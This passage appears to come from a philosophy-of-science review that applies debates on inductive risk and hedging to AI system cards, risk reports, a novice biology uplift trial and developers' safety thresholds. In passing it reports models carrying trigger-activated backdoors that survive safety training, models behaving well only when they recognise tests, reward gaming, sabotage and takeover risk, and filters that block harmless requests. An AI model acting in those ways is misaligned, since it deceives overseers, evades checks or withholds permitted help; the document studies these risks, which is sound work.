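Ward and Creel (2024) extend this argument in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*. They agree with John that hedging cannot preserve the value-free ideal, mainly because scientists would have to give up too much useful information to reach virtual certainty. Very few general claims about the climate, new vaccines or child development are as certain as "coal burns". To reach that level of certainty, scientists might have to say that the average surface temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century, which would be useless for planning. Ward and Creel also cite the philosopher Daniel Steel, who points out that scientists can be uncertain even about what is possible.

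They nevertheless think that Betz was right to look for a political reason to hedge. They find it in public justification, the principle that a state may coerce people only for reasons that it can justify to all of them. On their view, a scientific claim can serve as such a reason only if shared standards of evaluation support it. People need not agree with the claim or know the standards, as long as they would accept the standards if they were reasonably well informed. Agreement among scientists is a useful sign that a claim qualifies, but companies can pay for research that delays agreement, as tobacco firms did, or that produces it too early.

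Their main example is a drug that helps rodents with a version of Parkinson's disease. Some researchers think that nobody should draw conclusions about people from rodents, or call a drug effective without knowing how it works. Others point out that many successful drugs would have failed these requirements. Both views are reasonable, so shared standards don't support the claim that the drug slows Parkinson's disease. They may support the claim that it slows the disease in a rodent model by four to six weeks, because both groups accept the same rules for running trials on rodents. That claim is much less certain than "coal burns", but everyone can assess it by the same standards.

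Ward and Creel read the IPCC's ranges in this way. Climate modellers make different and mostly defensible assumptions, and by giving a range that covers their results, the IPCC avoids choosing one team's assumptions over another's. This seems a better account of what the IPCC achieves than Betz's, because it does not require certainty. But hedging of this kind still needs some common ground, and somebody must decide which disagreements are reasonable enough to justify a hedge. A campaigner who rejects all climate models, for example, will not be satisfied with a range drawn from several of them.

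Ward and Creel claim only that scientists have a good reason to hedge, and that other reasons can outweigh it. They offer no rule for cases where a fair hedge would be too complicated for non-experts to follow. They accept that hedging passes some hard choices on to officials, but point out that officials have options scientists lack, such as postponing a decision or putting it to a vote.

### Whose values should scientists use?

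Democratic alignment (unrelated to AI alignment) is the proposal that if scientists cannot keep values out of their advice, they should use the public's values instead of their own. Under this proposal, a scientist who must risk either a false alarm or a missed danger should choose as the public would. John opposes it in *Against Alignment* (2025), which the University of Cambridge lists under the subtitle "the value of non-democratic science".

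He also argues against it in *Weber's Elephant* (2025). According to Bschir and Lohse's *On Elephants and Octopuses* (2025), John thinks scientific methods often contain "as-if" value judgments. Scientists work as if somebody had decided that one outcome matters more than another, although nobody consciously did. For example, an epidemiologist who models infections and deaths but not missed schooling may never have decided that schooling matters less. If such values are built into a discipline's methods, its members cannot replace them with the public's values without changing the methods that give them their authority as experts. John also doubts that scientists can solve the problem by disclosing their values, since they may not know what those values are.

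Bobadilla argues that alignment works only if public debate produces a single, clear set of values. Where the public is divided, scientists have to choose whom to align with, and their own values influence that choice. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Managing Values in Science* (2026), warns that systematic alignment would make science less able to help the public improve its values over time. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, questions whether scientists quantifying value-laden concepts have as much freedom as alignment requires. Bobadilla's objection is the hardest for the IPCC to meet, because its public is the whole world.

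John proposes instead that governments consult several groups of experts. Each group would make its own recommendation, combining scientific, ethical and political considerations, and politicians would choose among the recommendations. The proposal takes its name from the fable of the blind men who each feel a different part of an elephant, and from the sociologist Max Weber, who wanted scientists and politicians to keep to separate tasks.

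His example is from 2021, when the UK's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation advised against COVID-19 vaccination for adolescents. The committee considered the direct health benefits to adolescents but left out indirect benefits such as less time in self-isolation and slower spread of the virus. The principle "do no harm", from medical ethics, also shaped how it judged the risks. Ministers did not follow the advice. John thinks they were justified, even though the committee had good evidence for what it said, because they could reasonably weigh the benefits differently. Under his proposal, they might also have heard from a panel of education experts who had started from the harm of missed school.

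Bschir and Lohse share John's doubts about alignment but want experts to work through their differences before they report. They object that the elephant fable assumes everybody is touching the same animal. Experts may disagree about whether a pandemic is mainly a medical problem, so Bschir and Lohse prefer the image of an octopus, which changes shape with its surroundings. In their model, a mixed panel would question each member's assumptions and then offer ministers a few options with different priorities, such as protecting individual health or limiting the social costs of a long lockdown. They think this would overwhelm ministers less than many separate recommendations would, and make it harder for ministers to pick whichever expert suits them.

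The two proposals are similar in that both leave the final choice to politicians and neither requires the experts to agree. Bschir and Lohse have the better case on catching mistakes, because a minister is unlikely to notice that an epidemiologist's model leaves out something any hospital doctor would have spotted. But a panel that filters proposals also decides which views ministers see, and people outside may never learn what it dropped. Experts could get most of both benefits by criticising each other's drafts and then publishing separate recommendations.

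John's proposal is also hard to reconcile with his defence of the IPCC. He thinks the IPCC gives people with opposed interests a shared set of claims, which panels that openly disagree about values cannot do. John acknowledges this objection, though Bschir and Lohse think he underestimates it. His distinction between private and public communication suggests a way to keep both ideas. Panels that advise a known government could make recommendations, while the IPCC, which has many audiences, could limit itself to claims that all of them could accept. But governments often publish the advice they receive, so a recommendation meant for one minister also reaches readers who have quite different things at stake.

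## What do these arguments imply for AI evaluations, technical reports and risk claims?

John has worked on AI. From 2016 to March 2020, he and the philosopher Anna Alexandrova led a project at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI). According to LCFI's *Science of Intelligence and its Values*, the project considered what the science of intelligence should study, which methods it should use, and how researchers should tell the public about its dangers and promise. But John does not seem to have worked on inductive risk in AI, so the applications of his 2015 arguments below are either other authors' work or inferences from his premises.

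### Values in alignment research and benchmarks

Empirical alignment research tests ways of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung argues that this field is "strongly value-laden", partly because of inductive risk. The field is young and its methods are unsettled, yet its results help companies decide which systems to release. In one experiment Dung cites, researchers trained language models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a trigger, and standard safety training sometimes failed to remove the behaviour. Understating that result may help an unsafe system reach the public, and overstating it may discredit methods that usually work.

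Dung's other reason comes from Alexandrova's work on well-being. She calls a claim "mixed" if it is empirical but uses a term whose definition depends on a value judgment. "This training method makes the model less harmful" is a mixed claim, because people disagree about what counts as harm. John's high standard of evidence helps little with such claims. More evidence can make researchers more confident that paid raters found the model's answers harmless, but it can't show that the raters had the right idea of harm.

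Betz would advise researchers to state the assumption, for example "if these raters are good judges of harm, the method reduces harm". Dung replies mainly that researchers don't do this. None of the alignment studies he discusses labels any assumption as ethical in its abstract. Betz could accept that criticism, since it concerns the field's habits and not his proposal. But Dung also thinks that stating every value assumption would produce an unmanageable set of conditions. He recommends stating the important and disputed ones, and wants people outside the field, such as citizens' panels, to examine the rest.

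In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue that researchers face inductive risk when they draw conclusions from benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Their example is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams built models to predict facts about the lives of 15-year-olds, such as their school grades. The best score for grades was 0.19, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are unpredictable, governments may design less effective policies. If they wrongly conclude that the outcomes are predictable, governments may trust algorithms too much and misdirect public money. Freiesleben and Zezulka think weighing these errors "inevitably involves value judgments".

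Their remedy resembles Betz's. They recommend that researchers spell out the assumptions that connect a score to a conclusion, look for evidence about each one, and narrow the conclusion to what that evidence supports. For example, when a team rebuilt the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The original scores were therefore more reliable for ranking the models than for judging how good each one was.

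A safety test may likewise show that a new model is about as dangerous as an older one without showing how dangerous either is. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Opus 5.5 model reports that it "differed only modestly" from an earlier model in tests of chemical and biological risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers measure added risk against different baselines, and that if the baselines keep moving, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing.

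### What does "no significant difference" mean?

Benchmarks are also a poor guide to whether AI would help a beginner do dangerous biology, since answering questions well is different from helping someone in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their usual safety filters. Participants worked without guidance on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

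The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the AI users (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the others (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The interval shows which true ratios are reasonably compatible with the data. At the lower end, AI would cut a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters, and at the upper end it would multiply that chance by more than two and a half. "No significant difference" means that the data don't rule out a ratio of 1, which would be no effect, but they also don't rule out a ratio of 2, which would be a doubling of the novice's chance.

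The trial was so uninformative on this point because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. When the task was to grow human cells, 68.8% of the AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main test.

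Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. This is a bolder claim than "we observed no significant difference", and whether the evidence is good enough for it depends on what counts as substantial. A reader who would worry only about a fivefold increase can rely on the claim, but one who would worry about a 50% increase cannot. It is reasonable to worry about a 50% increase when a weapon could kill thousands of people.

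A minister who read only the headline result could easily repeat Lord de Mauley's mistake of treating an unproven danger as a disproven one. Hong and colleagues guard against this by warning readers not to treat their findings as a worst-case estimate, partly because the models and people's skill in using them will improve. Many AI evaluations give readers less information. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed tests of bias in hiring tools and found that researchers reported results without any estimate of variability 75% of the time. If Hong and colleagues had done the same, readers would have seen only 5.2% and 6.6%, and might have thought that AI made novices slightly worse.

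### Guarding against a danger without asserting it

Developers often have to choose safeguards before the evidence is clear. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models, including filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them. It said that its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution", and that it might remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. In a longer report on the decision, Anthropic gave two practical reasons for acting early. It wanted to have the protections ready before it had to use them, and to start improving them.

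The threshold formula supports this decision. If leaving out protections a model needs would be 99 times as bad as adding protections it doesn't need, Anthropic should add them once the probability that the model needs them is above 0.01. If the probability is 0.30, it makes sense to add the protections without calling the model dangerous. A journal that requires a probability of 0.95 should still refuse to publish the claim that the model gives novices dangerous help. Levi's distinction between accepting a claim and acting on it is useful here, even if we reject his account of acceptance.

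Anthropic's policy at the time turned this reasoning into a rule. It required the stricter protections if a model reached a danger threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The policy therefore favoured protection when there was doubt, much like a law that keeps a pesticide off the market until its maker proves it safe.

Anthropic has since changed the wording. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has a threshold for systems that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic recommends that all developers of such systems make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This still puts the burden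 of proof on the developer, but Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendation if others don't. It does commit to keeping its protections at least as strong as those of 2025. Someone must still judge how strong the argument has to be, and John's question about epistemic standards applies to that judgment too.

In the September system card, Anthropic writes that it will "treat" Opus 5.5 as having the abilities relevant to known types of chemical and biological weapon. This describes a decision about safeguards and commits Anthropic to less than the claim that the model has those abilities, but a journalist reading quickly could easily miss the difference.

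Doubt has the opposite effect under the current threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it only if Anthropic determines either that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, or will do so, and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "confidently ruling out" an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It decided that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, which was sensible given that it did not fully trust that judgment.

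Caution also has drawbacks. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily gave its cybersecurity filters a wider safety margin while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests they block. The wider margin makes the filters more likely to block a programmer's innocent question about security. Developers can block fewer harmless requests if they know who their users are, because they can better judge how much harm a mistake would do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. This arrangement resembles the floating standards obligation, although it governs access rather than assertion.

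### Who can rely on a system card?

A system card is public communication in John's sense, while a report to a regulator or to the developer's own board is private. If John's premises are right, a developer's staff should be willing to warn the board of a danger on weaker evidence than they would need to assert the danger in a system card, as long as they explain how weak the evidence is.

In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", but the card's summary gives no figure. A programmer choosing a coding assistant can probably rely on the rating, since she would make the same choice whether the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000.

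Now suppose an official is deciding whether to require an extra safeguard that would prevent the catastrophe, and that the catastrophe would be 9,999 times as bad as requiring the safeguard needlessly. Her threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9,999), or 1 in 10,000. She should require the safeguard if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, but not if it is 1 in 100,000. A reasonable person could call either chance low, so the rating is almost useless to her without a number or the reasoning behind it.

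The rating also combines the probability of an outcome with confidence in the finding, which the IPCC reports separately. Earlier in September, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to its own greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. A reader who sees only the new rating cannot tell whether harm has become more likely or Anthropic has become less sure.

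Specialists can look up the reasoning in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). One of its eight main claims is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four weaker claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several pieces of moderate evidence can justify a strong conclusion, but not if they all share the same weakness. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, several of the four supporting claims may be wrong for the same reason.

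Under the current policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At least 200 employees also receive the full text. Anthropic may cut material from the public version for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, and it discloses each cut. Members of the public can't ask what "low" means, as board members can, so they need a fuller explanation but may get a shorter one.

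### Does anything enforce a shared standard?

John defends high standards on the assumption that scientists share them and institutions uphold them. Clinical trials have some conventions of this kind, such as publicly registering the main outcome before the trial begins. Hong and colleagues did this, so they could not later pick whichever result looked best. This mattered because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, although the funders had no authority over its design.

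Developers who report on their own products have a financial interest in the result and no common convention to restrain them. A reader cannot assume that two companies mean the same thing by "low" risk. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and calls on countries to harmonise their "standards of evidence" to avoid a race to the bottom. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common thresholds, which for misuse risks are based on expected harm. For biology, however, the proposal lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, which are a key input.

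Outsiders can at least compare what developers publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, and did not test the models.

Evaluators with access to a developer's models can go further, though the terms of access matter. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. METR (2026) thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses this process, but readers cannot tell whether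 any edits softened the summary.

Newer agreements give evaluators more access and more freedom. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR and three other organisations, which publish independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI can still redact confidential information and ask for delays.

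These evaluators are what Moore calls trust proxies. They are well placed to test John's sociological premise because they can compare a developer's public claims with what its staff know. However, these arrangements do not set a shared standard for how much evidence a developer needs before it calls a risk low, and two evaluators could reasonably disagree about that.

Redactions are another difficulty, because readers cannot tell whether a cut protects a trade secret or hides an awkward result. Anthropic's policy offers a good partial solution in the external review of its Risk Reports. Reviewers see a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly on whether the cuts are justified and whether the missing material bears on their disagreements. But the policy requires such a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the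 cuts would prevent readers from judging the conclusions, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. Opus 5.5 would not trigger the requirement because Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold, so the developer's own judgment helps decide when external review is required.

### Consensus reports and personal warnings

Both large panels and individuals make public claims about the future of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts contributed to, is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC report. Bengio and his colleagues describe wide disagreement among experts about the danger that people could lose control of AI systems, and do not endorse a single probability. Paul Christiano, who helped to pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, was much blunter at the Hinton Lectures in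 Toronto in November 2026. According to the Forbes Australia article *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he said he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

The best argument for holding the panel to a high standard is John's argument for the IPCC, that governments with opposed interests can then all use its findings. The best argument against it is that strong evidence about AI arrives late. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A panel that waits for such studies will mostly describe systems people have stopped using, and it may leave out what worries specialists most, as the IPCC did with the Antarctic ice in 2007. The panel can avoid that omission by reporting that experts disagree, but some readers will take this to mean there is no need to act.

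Christiano was also speaking publicly, and many people who cannot assess his reasons will defer to his reputation. Some may make large decisions because of what he said, such as abandoning a career or halting a useful project. If experts often raised alarms on evidence their colleagues found weak, the public would have less reason to defer to any of them. But a takeover would be very bad and hard to reverse, and waiting for proof could leave it too late to prevent one. John concedes that scientists may have a duty to speak out in such cases.

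The case for speaking seems stronger here, because Christiano offered a personal judgment, not an established finding. He also claimed only that the risk was high, which could be well supported even if a takeover was unlikely. And he gave a reason that others can examine: training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading.

His warning would have been more useful with a probability. Some people would call a 5% chance of a disaster on this scale high, while others would use the word only for chances above 50%. A probability would also make his warning easier to judge later. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2029, a forecast of 90% will look badly wrong, but a forecast of 10% will not.
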